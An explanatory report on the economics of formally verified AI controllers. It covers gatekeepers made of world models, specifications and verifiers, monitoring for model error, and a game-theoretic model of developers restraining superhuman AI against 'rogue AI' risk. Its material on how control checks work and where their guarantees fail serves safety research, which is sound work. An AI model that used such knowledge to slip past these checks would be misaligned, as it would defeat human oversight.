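# The economic payoff of formally verified AI controllers and the cost of building their formal models

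## What a formally verified AI controller is and what is claimed for it

A controller is the part of a machine or business process that decides what happens next, such as how much power goes to a heater, which generator starts up, or which lorry takes which load. A formally verified AI controller, or verified controller for short, is an AI system that does this job and has a computer-checked mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety requirement. The proof depends on a mathematical description of the process, and much of the difficulty and cost of the idea comes from that dependence.

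Control engineers have long proved guarantees about how simple systems behave. Researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI now want similar guarantees for controllers built from large neural networks and used in power grids, factories, supply chains and drug manufacture. Some also claim that a guarantee would be worth so much to the operators of these systems that they would adopt verified controllers even if no law required it.

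### A heated tank

Suppose an AI system controls the heater for a tank of liquid that has to stay hot for production but must never go above 90 °C. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) Once a minute, the system reads the temperature and sets the heater power u, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). It may have learned to do this from electricity prices and customer orders, and perhaps nobody understands how it chooses the settings.

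The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the tank behaves. Here one line is enough:

T′ = T + 2u − 0.02(T − 20) + w

T is the temperature now and T′ the temperature a minute later. Each minute, full power adds 2 °C and the tank loses 2% of the difference between its temperature and the room's, which is 20 °C. The last term, w, stands for whatever the engineers cannot predict, such as draughts or a surge of cold liquid at the inlet. They assume only that w lies between −0.5 and +0.5 °C and attach no probabilities to it, so the proof must cover every value in the range. If the range is wide enough, the model allows at least everything the real tank can do. Such a model is called a *sound over-approximation*, and a guarantee about it also holds for the tank.

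The *specification* states precisely what is acceptable, for example that T never exceeds 90. In messier settings, it more often limits a probability. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of requiring a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing excludes accidents that would have happened anyway.

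The *verifier* establishes that the controller meets the specification within the world model. For the tank, it uses the highest temperature the model allows a minute later, which is 0.98T + 0.9 + 2u when the current temperature is T and the power is u. A small program computes that number before each setting takes effect. If it is 90 or less, the AI's choice goes ahead. Otherwise a *backup controller* takes over, which here means turning the heater off. Even from exactly 90 °C, the hottest the tank can then get is 0.98 × 90 + 0.9 = 89.1 °C. So a tank at or below 90 °C is still at or below 90 °C a minute later, whichever controller acted, and the same argument applies to every minute after that. The proof does not depend on what goes on inside the AI. The world model, specification and verifier make up a *gatekeeper* when they are used together in this way to decide which actions may go ahead.

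In real equipment, a thick heating element keeps giving off heat after the power is cut, so turning it off at 90 °C would be too late and the check has to look further ahead. In a design that Dalrymple describes, the verifier must show before every action that the backup controller could very probably still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once. The check at the previous step has already shown that the backup can very probably return the system to safety.

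The *proof certificate* is a record of the proof in a form that a simple program can check. For the tank, it is a few lines of arithmetic. For a neural network running part of a power grid, it could be far too long for anyone to read, and the system that found the proof might itself be an AI that nobody trusts. People can still rely on the proof if they trust the program that checks it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking.

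### What the proof covers and what it leaves out

Suppose an electrician replaces the heating element with a stronger one that adds 3 °C a minute at full power instead of 2. At 89.5 °C the gatekeeper still permits about 70% power, and the tank can now reach 90.7 °C within a minute. The proof about the equation is still correct, but the equation no longer describes the tank. A temperature sensor that reads low would cause the same problem, as would a failed stirrer that lets a hot layer form at the top.

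Small doubts about the model add up quickly. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tank takes one step per minute, or 525,600 a year. With a one-in-a-million chance of model error at each step, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without a breach. To reduce the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need to reduce ε to about two in ten billion, and they could not establish a rate that low by observing one tank, however long they observed it.

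As part of the remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and handing over to a trustworthy backup when they appear, since some systems, such as a moving car, cannot simply be turned off. In the tank, a monitor would detect the stronger element on the first warm-up. From 60 °C at full power, the model allows at most 61.7 °C a minute later, and the new element would typically produce 62.2 °C. Monitoring catches this sort of error well, but it is less effective against a sensor that drifts by a tenth of a degree a month, because the readings still look plausible. The main technical objection to the approach is that it may be impossible to build a good enough model of something much more complicated than a tank.

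The other remedy is to make the model more pessimistic, which costs money. With w limited to half a degree, the AI can hold the tank at an average of 89.5 °C, a *safety margin* of half a degree. If the engineers widen the range to a full degree, the margin has to double. Beyond 1.4 °C, no proof exists, because the model then allows the tank to overheat even with the heater off. However, an operator who holds the tank at 85 °C today because they distrust the control system could run it 4.5 degrees hotter with the half-degree margin, and in some processes that means more product per hour.

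The word "guarantee" also covers more than proofs of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verification from level 0, which gives no quantitative assurance, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Level 8 is a search through possible situations, with a formula for how much it has covered. A revised thesis by Dalrymple (2024), also titled *Safeguarded AI*, went a step lower and accepted some estimates that are certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computing time. Because "quantitative safety guarantees" can refer to different levels, a buyer needs to know which one the seller means.

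### Where the economic claim comes from

The idea grew out of the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal that Dalrymple and others developed in online posts in 2022 and 2023. The original plan was for people and AI systems to build a formal model of much of the world together, then use it to verify an AI powerful enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, a follow-up by Turan, Collins and colleagues, proposed starting with smaller, single-domain applications that institutions could soon use to make decisions, which made usefulness to customers part of the plan.

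*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned this into a general argument, without figures. It argues that guaranteed systems could plausibly stay competitive with AI that has no guarantees. Thorough testing has to be paid for again with every new AI system, which tempts developers to cut corners, whereas a specification and a verification method can be reused for the next system at a much lower extra cost. That is plausible for the tank, where a new AI could replace the old one without any change to the proof. Reuse helps less when the plant itself changes, because the world model then has to be revised.

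The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the agency committed £59 million over four years, with Dalrymple as programme director. The thesis sets out three claims by sceptics and gives each to one branch of the programme to challenge:

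- Nobody can put real-world safety into a precise mathematical statement. Against this, the programme would build a tool with which experts who are not mathematicians could write models and specifications of their own systems, such as power grids or epidemics.
- Even with such a specification, "it wouldn't be economically competitive" to train an AI that provably satisfies it. The answer would be a learned controller for some important complex system, with verified limits on its probability of failure, that beats uncertified rivals on both performance and resilience. A simulation would be enough.
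- Even if such systems existed, nobody would really use them, because "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". Only an organisation running one in actual production would count as a rebuttal.

Only the third claim bears on voluntary adoption, and ARIA has not always worded it the same way. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from August of that year, states it as the view that systems with guarantees would bring "no additional economic value" over ordinary AI. But a verified controller could add value and still find no buyers, if certifying it takes ten years or if the savings go to someone other than the firm that pays for it. Evidence that verified controllers add value therefore does not by itself show that firms would adopt them voluntarily.

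For this branch, ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to study what customers need and draft models by hand. A second phase of £8.2 or £8.4 million (the call gives both figures) would then fund two to four teams to work towards a product. The two phases together make up a little under a quarter of the programme's budget. ARIA's stretch goal was to have an operator using the technology in day-to-day work by 2028. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme has since changed course because general-purpose AI improved faster than its planners had expected.

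### How much value the programme promised

The programme's documents are easy to misread because they give the value in two different units. In May 2026, a thesis by Ammann, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, replaced Dalrymple's.

| Document | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, on the final demonstration | billions of pounds | net present value of full deployment |
| Dalrymple, on choosing application areas | hundreds of millions of pounds a year | social and economic benefit |
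| ARIA, call of August 2024 | billions of pounds | "total value" of successful deployment |
| Ammann, May 2026 | hundreds of millions of pounds a year | social or economic impact in mature deployment |

The figures in the first and last rows differ by a factor of ten because they measure different things, not because ARIA reduced the benefit it promised. One is a net present value, which is the total of all future gains minus costs, each discounted to today's money. The other is a yearly flow, which was already in the 2024 thesis. The two are consistent under ordinary assumptions, but not under all assumptions. For example, £300 million a year for twenty years, discounted at 5%, is worth about £3.7 billion today before costs, while £100 million a year for ten years, discounted at 10%, is worth only about £0.6 billion.

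Both figures are thresholds for choosing where to work, not measurements of what any verified controller has earned. They include benefits to society as a whole, but an operator deciding whether to buy a controller will count only its own share.

### Why proponents expect operators to adopt without being forced

The argument for formally verified AI controllers starts from AI's unreliability, which, according to ARIA's call, "sharply limits AI's usefulness, especially in safety-critical domains". Dalrymple required that unreliability already be a serious barrier to automation in any application area chosen. Ammann describes two losses, security incidents that nobody prevents and useful applications that nobody adopts for lack of trust.

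On this view, more testing will not remove the barrier. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and a clean result is weak evidence about the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may well become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A proof covers every situation the model allows, including those that no tester thought of. ARIA compares the result to the assurance people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. With that assurance, operators could let a powerful optimiser run equipment that they now run cautiously, and the savings would pay for the proof.

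Another reason Dalrymple wants adoption to pay for itself is that his wider plan calls for AI developers around the world to confine their most capable systems to guaranteed uses for about a decade. They are more likely to agree if those uses earn a reasonable share of what unconstrained AI would earn (the *value fraction*).

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that, because unreliability keeps AI from being used, a proof of safety would lead to its use. The tank's owner could fit an ordinary cut-out switch that turns off the heater at 88 °C, let any AI run the tank below that temperature, and get most of the safety for the price of the switch. The gatekeeper would only let the tank run a degree or two hotter, with fewer interruptions. Verification offers more where a simple switch isn't enough, as on a power grid, where disconnecting equipment at the wrong moment can itself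 cause a blackout. But those systems are also the hardest to model.

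## How much value would be enough for voluntary adoption

Whether the sums ARIA hopes for would be enough depends on who is choosing. An AI developer or a government deciding whether to hold back its most capable AI for years has far more to give up than a grid or factory operator, which only has to choose a controller.

### The operator's threshold

An operator adopts a verified controller if its net present value (NPV) is higher than that of the best alternative. The alternatives include keeping the present controls, buying a conventional optimiser, and running an uncertified AI behind a simple cut-out switch like the one on the tank. Dalrymple accepts this test when he writes that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The NPV includes the costs of accidents only to the extent that the operator would pay them.

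The value fraction, α₀, is a poor predictor of whether a plant will voluntarily adopt a verified controller. Suppose, for illustration, that unconstrained AI would be worth £10 million to a plant and a verified controller £9 million. The value fraction is 90%, yet a plant that is free to choose will buy the unconstrained AI. At a second plant, unconstrained AI would also be worth £10 million and a verified controller only £0.5 million, but the insurer refuses to cover unconstrained AI and a conventional optimiser is worth £0.4 million. That plant adopts the verified controller at a value fraction of 5%.

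### The developer's threshold

For those who could build unconstrained AI, the value fraction matters a great deal. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis has an appendix that models their choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each player picks "mainstream" AI or "safe design", which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The restriction lasts T years, until those systems have made the world resilient enough to rogue AI for everyone to lift it. Until then, safe design earns the fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn each year. Afterwards it earns the full amount. Over the whole future, the share of value that a player keeps is

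α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

γ is the yearly discount factor, the value today of a pound received a year from now. Dalrymple uses a discount rate of 5.33%, the US central bank's policy rate when he was writing, so γ = 1/1.0533, or about 0.95. If income is the same every year forever, γᵀ is the share of its present value that comes from income after year T, and the remaining 1 − γᵀ comes from income up to then.

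Dalrymple hopes a successful programme would achieve T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%. About 40.5% of the present value then falls within the ten years and 59.5% after them, so the player keeps a share α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66. About nine tenths of that share comes from the years after the restriction ends.

The payoffs need a scale and some probabilities. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out safe is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. The other inputs are:

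- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, and safe design with probability 0.6%.
- A player who loses the race to safe mainstream AI keeps β = 10% of the winner's value. A player who loses to a safe design keeps at least 99%, because Dalrymple assumes that its builders would share the benefits.
- Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins 5% of the time.

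If both players choose safe design, each gets almost the full 0.66. If both choose mainstream, half of the cases end in an accident and the rest yield 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, which averages 0.28 overall. A player who chooses mainstream against a safe rival wins safely in 95% × 50% = 47.5% of cases. The small chance that the safe rival wins and shares adds 0.03, for a total of 0.51. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival gets about 0.03 from the small chance of winning and 0.05 from what a mainstream winner leaves.

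| Own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, restraint yields 0.66 and racing 0.51; if the rival races, racing yields 0.28 and restraint 0.08. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning neither player gains by switching alone, but both players prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the same structure a trust dilemma and contrasts it with the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does, so mutual racing is the only stable outcome.

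In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a disaster has no effect on when a player should deploy, because waiting does not make the disaster any less likely. Dalrymple's numbers are similar when the rival is mainstream, since restraint then lowers the accident risk only from 50% to 47.5%. But if the rival is also holding back, restraint lowers it from 47.5% to 0.6%. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether a rival might hold back, and a larger economic return from safe AI matters only if the rival might.

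### What the economic dividend adds

The figures below are calculations from the thesis's stated parameters. Mutual restraint is stable when a player gets at least as much from it as from going mainstream alone:

0.989α ≥ 0.475 + 0.049α

This gives α ≥ 0.505. Between 0.28 and 0.505, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 0.28, each player would rather both race than both hold back, which Dalrymple calls a deadlock.

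If the restriction lasts up to about 13 years (T ≤ 13), the income that arrives afterward is enough to push α above 0.505, even if safe AI earns nothing in the meantime (α₀ = 0). Restraint is then stable without the economic dividend. A 15-year restriction requires an α₀ of about 9%, a 30-year restriction about 37%, and a permanent one 50.5%.

Dalrymple's target was more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in less than 15 years. Exactly 5% for exactly 15 years gives α = 0.486, just short of the threshold. At 5%, the longest stable restriction is a little over 14 years, about one year longer than without the dividend.

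Dalrymple's chart puts the current perception of safe design at a 30-year restriction and a 3% dividend, which is a deadlock, and the perception after a successful programme at 13 years and 6%, which is a stag hunt. Doubling the dividend alone would raise α only from 0.23 to 0.26, still a deadlock, but shortening the restriction to 13 years alone would produce a stag hunt. In this model, then, a programme meant to change minds should concentrate on finishing sooner.

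The dividend also reduces the confidence a player needs in its rival before choosing safe design. A player needs that confidence because it loses so much if it holds back alone. With a ten-year restriction and no dividend, it must be at least 70% confident that the rival will hold back too. With α₀ at 16.9%, that threshold falls to 57%.

### How the result depends on accident risk

Most of the other inputs hardly affect the threshold. β has no effect, because a player whose rival is holding back never loses to mainstream AI. Raising the accident risk of safe design from 0.6% to 5% moves the threshold only from 0.505 to 0.53. This makes proofs harder to justify, because a guarantee about eight times weaker would support nearly the same bargain.

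Whether restraint is stable depends mainly on p, the accident risk of mainstream AI. The condition is approximately α ≥ 1 − p, because a player is choosing between a nearly certain α and a gamble that yields 1 with probability 1 − p. The table shows the value fraction α that safe design needs at different levels of risk.

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | T = 10 years | T = 15 years | T = 30 years |
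|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 9% | 37% |
| 30% | 28% | 46% | 63% |
| 15% | 65% | 74% | 82% |
| 10% | 78% | 83% | 89% |

At Dalrymple's hoped-for 16.9% and ten years, restraint is stable only if the players put the accident risk at 34% or more. He chose his 50% as the "minimally confident" value, the one with the smallest worst-case error when the truth could lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, rather than estimating it from evidence. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but a developer who believes its AI is fairly safe will not use it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a similar two-player model, assumes that a racing player who wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. In Dalrymple's model, that 15% risk would require verified systems to earn about 65% of what unconstrained AI would, far above the 5% target.

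A lower discount rate also makes restraint easier to sustain, because most of the reward for restraint comes late. The US policy rate was between 3.75% and 4% in October 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). At the midpoint, and with the accident risk back at 50%, restraint is stable without any dividend for about 18 years instead of 13, and a 30-year restriction needs a value fraction of 27% instead of 37%. A company that discounts at an illustrative 10% would hold out for only seven years without a dividend. To hold out for ten years, it would need a value fraction of about 20%, more than Dalrymple hoped for.

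### What counts as zero

The model's payoff scale makes restraint look worse than it probably is, because it assigns 0 both to an accident and to a year in which safe AI earns nothing. People in such a year would still have an ordinary economy and ordinary lives, which nearly everyone would prefer to a catastrophe.

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* avoids the problem by giving the status quo a value between winning the race and losing control of the AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of losing control is enough to make mutual restraint stable. On Dalrymple's scale, this values restraint at 0.9 of a safe win, regardless of how much AI earns in the meantime.

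The correction could be large. Take the hardest ten-year case in the table, with a 10% accident risk and a required value fraction of 78%. If a year of ordinary life is worth half as much as a year with safe unconstrained AI, verified systems would have to supply about 55% of the difference between the two. If it is worth four fifths as much, they would have to supply nothing. (Both proportions are illustrative.)

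Americans seem to put a high price on avoiding deadly risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. A government that reasoned this way could accept a low value fraction, but a company might not, because its accounts would show the lost revenue but only a small part of the averted harm.

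However, delay may lead to deaths as well as lost income. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting from the point of view of people alive now. Dalrymple's formula counts each year of restriction only as lost returns, so anyone who expects advanced AI to cure fatal diseases would demand a shorter T or a larger dividend than those in the table.

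### The "safety tax" objection

When the thesis came out, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* introduced it on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that aiming for only 5% of the value of unconstrained AI amounts to a "95% safety tax", and doubted that such a system would have enough economic appeal to spread. Another replied that the 5% seemed to apply only until the period of acute risk was over.

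The reply's reading of the thesis is correct. Under that reading, the loss over the whole future is (1 − α₀)(1 − γᵀ). At Dalrymple's discount rate, a 95% tax for 15 years loses about 51% of the total value, and his more hopeful case, where α₀ is 16.9% and the tax lasts ten years, loses 34%. Both losses are still very large. The company that discounts at 10% loses 72% under the 15-year tax.

The reply does not apply to an individual operator, because no single plant's choice of controller ends the period of acute risk. The operator would be buying a controller with a twentieth of the benefit of an unconstrained one, and would do so only if the unconstrained one were unavailable or too great a financial risk to the operator itself.

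Another option is to apply the safety tax to fewer actions. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* points out that making 0.1% of an AI's actions a hundred times more expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. If safe design likewise lost only a tenth of the value, α₀ would be 90%, which is enough for every case in the table. But Dalrymple's model restricts all use of superhuman AI, and a selective restriction works only if someone can tell in advance which actions could be catastrophic. The essay concedes that the risk might be spread across too many tasks for a selective restriction to work.

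The programme no longer relies on this bargain. Ammann's 2026 thesis contains neither the game nor the 5% target, and in it Ammann considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. For the applications the programme still funds, adoption depends on the operator's threshold.

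## Choosing an application and measuring the gain over conventional optimisation

Whether a verified controller can pass the operator's test depends on the process it would run and how good the current controls are. ARIA's August 2024 call for proposals lists seven criteria for choosing a process, and ARIA expected a suitable area for an early demonstration to meet all seven.

| Criterion | What it requires | Failure it screens out |
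|---|---|---|
| Scalable | The same type of problem comes in small and large versions | A project with nothing to test until the full-size model is ready |
| Known in principle | Scientists broadly agree on how the process works and can measure it in enough detail | A valid proof about a model that is scientifically wrong |
| Predictable in principle | Small errors in the starting measurements do not swamp the forecast | A model so uncertain that it permits no useful action |
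| In need of high trust | Unreliability is a serious barrier to using AI today | A guarantee that no customer needs |
| Free of unmanaged bias | The data are unbiased, or the team has a plan for dealing with the bias | A model that builds in past mistakes and amplifies them |
| Large in value | Successful deployment would be worth billions of pounds | Savings too small to repay the modelling and the proof |
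| Existing baseline | Some approximate or costly method handles large cases today | A claimed improvement that nobody can measure |

The bias criterion matters most where the data come from human decisions. If dispatchers have long been slow to send ambulances to some districts, a model fitted to their records will represent the delay as normal, and a controller could provably meet its specification while continuing the delay.

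On scientific knowledge, ARIA preferred problems that are hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts". A power grid is like this because engineers understand each line and transformer but have to manage thousands of them at once. ARIA did not apply the predictability criterion very strictly. Its examples include weather prediction, which is highly sensitive to initial conditions, though a forecast of probabilities a few days ahead might still qualify.

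The criteria also make the economic claim harder to support. Conventional optimisation is likely to do well on a process that scientists understand, that behaves predictably and that already has a controller. An area can therefore meet all seven criteria and still offer little gain from a new controller.

### How model predictive control works

In the process industries, the conventional method to beat is usually model predictive control (MPC), which the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes as the most successful advanced process control technology. Suppose the liquid in the heated tank must also stay above 80 °C, it is now at 85 °C, and the price of electricity will double in six minutes. (These numbers are illustrative.) Every minute, an MPC controller goes through four steps:

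1. It reads the temperature and takes the tank equation as its *model*, with the unpredictable term w set to zero.
2. It looks ahead over a fixed *horizon*, here 12 minutes, and searches the possible sequences of heater settings.
3. It scores each sequence by an *objective*, here the cost of electricity, and rules out any that breaks the *constraints*, here a temperature between 80 and 90 °C and a power between 0 and 1.
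4. It applies only the first setting of the cheapest sequence, waits a minute and starts again.

The cheapest plan here is one minute at about 30% power and five at full power, which brings the tank to 87.7 °C just before the price rises. The heater then stays off for six minutes while the tank cools to 80 °C. The controller runs the heater at 30% for the first minute and predicts that the tank will reach 84.3 °C. If a surge of cold liquid leaves the tank at 84.0 °C instead, the controller makes a new plan from that temperature. Because MPC constantly replans, it can often work well with a fairly rough model.

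The plan leaves the tank as cold as possible while electricity is still expensive, because the objective ignores everything after the twelfth minute. Engineers correct for this with a longer horizon or a *terminal cost*, an extra charge for ending in a bad position. In the general form given by Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, the controller chooses the settings u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimise

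F(x_N) + Σ ℓ(x_k, u_k), subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and g(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0

Here x is the state of the process, N the number of steps in the horizon, ℓ the cost of each step, F the terminal cost, f the model and g the constraints.

### What robust MPC proves

With w set to zero, a plan that reaches exactly 90 °C could overshoot in the real tank. *Robust* MPC plans for every value of w in its range. In one version, tube-based MPC, the controller makes its plan for an imaginary tank without disturbances, which has temperature z and power v. It keeps the real tank close to the imaginary one by setting

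u = v − 0.49(T − z)

If the real tank is 1 °C too warm, 0.98 °C of that excess would remain a minute later. The rule cuts the power by 49 percentage points, which removes the 0.98 °C and leaves only that minute's w as a deviation. The real temperature therefore stays within half a degree of z, and if the plan keeps z at or below 89.5 °C, the real tank never exceeds 90 °C. The corrections can raise or lower the power by up to a quarter of the heater's maximum, so the plan has to leave that much in reserve in both directions.

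The proof also needs to show that the controller always has a valid plan. Engineers ensure this by requiring every plan to end at a temperature the heater can hold. A minute later, the controller can follow the rest of the old plan and then hold that temperature for one more minute, so it still has a valid plan.

This is the same kind of guarantee that the gatekeeper gave for the tank, and it needs no AI. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) lists robust and tube-based methods as standard ways to handle bounded disturbances, and stochastic MPC for random ones. Stochastic MPC limits the probability of a breach, but engineers must model how likely each disturbance is. Conventional guarantees have the same weakness as the gatekeeper's. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) points out that an MPC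 controller keeps a building within its limits only as far as the model and the forecasts are accurate.

### What operations research proves

Operations research (OR), the mathematics of scheduling, routing and allocation, can also prove a limit on how far a plan is from the best possible one. Suppose a depot has seven loads of 4 tonnes each and lorries that carry 10 tonnes. The loads weigh 28 tonnes, so the depot would need at least three lorries even if it could split them. The best plan found so far uses four. The *optimality gap* is the difference between the plan and the proved minimum as a share of the plan, here 25%. A solver closes the gap by improving the plan or by raising the proved minimum. Only two whole loads fit in a lorry, so three lorries can take only six loads. This raises the proved minimum to four and reduces the gap to zero.

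On large problems, operators usually accept a solution slightly worse than the optimum. Liebeskind and colleagues let the solver in their building controller stop once it was within 1% of the optimum, or after two seconds.

The gap also limits how much any rival method could gain. For instance, if a solver has found a delivery plan that costs £100,000 a day and has proved that no plan costs less than £99,000, then no AI can save more than £1,000 a day on the same problem. To save more, it would have to change the problem, for example by forecasting orders better. The potential gain is greater on problems so large that the gap is still wide when the lorries have to leave.

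### What a verified learned controller could add

MPC has to solve its optimisation problem before the next decision is due. Brandner and Lucia note that this often becomes impossible when the model includes several phases of matter or the start-up of different units. Many chemical plants therefore still make their products in batches, following recipes that experts wrote by hand. A learned controller does most of its computing in advance. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a neural network, on the process or a simulation of it, to choose actions that earn more reward. The trained network could then control a system too large or too nonlinear for MPC to optimise in time.

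A trained network is also very fast. In tests by Liebeskind and colleagues, a learned controller chose a setting in 22 microseconds, while MPC took about four seconds. The extra speed made no difference there because the building needed a new setting only every 15 minutes, but it could matter a great deal where a controller must decide every few milliseconds.

However, an unverified network can be as fast as a verified one and handle systems just as large. Verification adds a proved limit on the probability that the network breaks its specification. This limit is most useful on systems too complex for robust or stochastic MPC, because those methods can already provide a guarantee on simpler ones.

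### Three baselines

The value added by a verified controller is the operator's gain with it minus the gain with the best alternative, which may be any of three:

- **Current operations**, which may mean a person adjusting valves or a simple controller that nobody has retuned for years.
- **Well-tuned MPC or OR**, with an up-to-date model and a solver suited to the problem.
- **Unverified AI with ordinary safeguards**, such as a cut-out switch, limits on its settings and a human supervisor.

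In its call, ARIA asks for better performance and robustness than "existing operations", which is usually the easiest of the three to beat. But ARIA set out to refute the claim that guaranteed-safe AI adds no value beyond mainstream AI, and testing that claim requires a comparison with unverified AI. A project could therefore meet the stated goal without testing the claim.

Under the same operating limits, the best unverified AI controller produces at least as much as the best verified one, because any verified controller could also run without its proof. The gains that justify the cost of verification therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as fewer unnecessary shutdowns, fewer accidents, cheaper insurance, permission to run closer to a limit, or permission to use AI at all.

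### A reactor example

Consider a chemical reactor that must stay below 100 °C and makes more product the hotter it runs. Each extra degree is worth £100,000 a year. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The temperature fluctuates with a standard deviation σ, and the plant sets its average temperature 3σ below the limit, so a controller that reduces σ lets the reactor run hotter.

| Controller | σ | Average temperature | Yearly gain over manual control |
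|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 2 °C | 94 °C | – |
| MPC | 1 °C | 97 °C | £300,000 |
| Learned controller | 0.8 °C | 97.6 °C | £360,000 |

The learned controller earns £360,000 a year more than current manual control but only £60,000 more than MPC. Over ten years, discounted at 10%, these gains have present values of about £2.2 million and £370,000. If verification and the other extra costs come to £1 million, the project gains about £1.2 million compared with manual control but loses about £630,000 compared with MPC. Even a perfect controller that held the reactor at exactly 100 °C would earn only £300,000 a year more than MPC. The verified controller adds no output compared with the same learned controller running without a proof and behind a cut-out switch.

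The margin in the example is statistical. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 740 will still exceed 100 °C. A proof that covers the worst case could require a wider margin, and if that margin exceeded 3 °C, the learned controller would earn less than MPC.

The calculation also assumes that the plant has already chosen the best average temperature for its present controller. If cautious operators run the reactor at 92 °C when its temperature fluctuations would allow 94 °C, they could gain £200,000 a year just by raising the setpoint. Zhao, Su and colleagues measure this gain separately in *LQG benchmarking for Economic Control Performance*. In one of their simulations, moving the average with the old controller captured about 30% of the benefit that eliminating all fluctuations would bring. Reducing the fluctuations as well raised the share to over 60%. Crediting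 the whole amount to the new controller would make its contribution look nearly twice as large as it is.

### Evidence on the value of MPC

Better process control, such as MPC, seems to be worth a few per cent of a plant's operating costs. Marlin, Perkins and colleagues (1991) identified benefits of 1.4 to 6% in seven industrial case studies. That range may be high, because companies tend to look for such benefits where they expect to find them.

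Careful estimates of the gain are scarce, partly because many companies stopped making them. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The future of advanced process control promises more benefits and sustained value*, studies to justify advanced control are no longer worth their cost, because the industry accepts it as best practice for most major processing units. *Advanced Process Control*, by the chemical industry engineers Hawkins and Hackney, reports that projects often went ahead without a formal economic analysis because everyone accepted that there were benefits. Companies that do estimate the gain often reason as in the reactor example. In Control Global's *Justifying APC*, an engineer at Enterprise Products describes using historical data to estimate how much closer to its limits a plant could run with less variation. The engineer adds that every project met or exceeded its estimate as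 soon as the controller was turned on, but this is the company's own account.

The most detailed evidence on how plants measure benefits comes from grinding mills, which crush ore. Wei and Craig's *Grinding Mill Circuits* surveyed 68 people in the industry in 2007. To measure the benefit of a new control system, 89% switched back and forth between it and the old one, which is a good design because both controllers face similar ore and conditions. Yet fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their cost-benefit methods. Most of the mills (63%) used simple PID controllers, which adjust a setting according to how far a measurement is from its target, and only a minority used model predictive control (MPC). At a mill that uses PID, MPC might also provide much of an AI controller's gain over current operations.

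MPC also loses value when nobody maintains it. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, applications commonly deliver only half their original value within three years, and 40% fail by about then for lack of support and monitoring. Suppose the reactor's temperature fluctuations have grown from 1 °C to 1.5 °C under a neglected MPC, so the plant now runs at 95.5 °C. A learned controller would then seem to add £210,000 a year, but retuning the MPC would recover £150,000 of that, and the learned controller would also need maintenance.

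### Reinforcement learning against MPC

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare RL directly with MPC. None of the learned controllers had a proof of safety, so the results show what learning adds, not counting the cost of verification.

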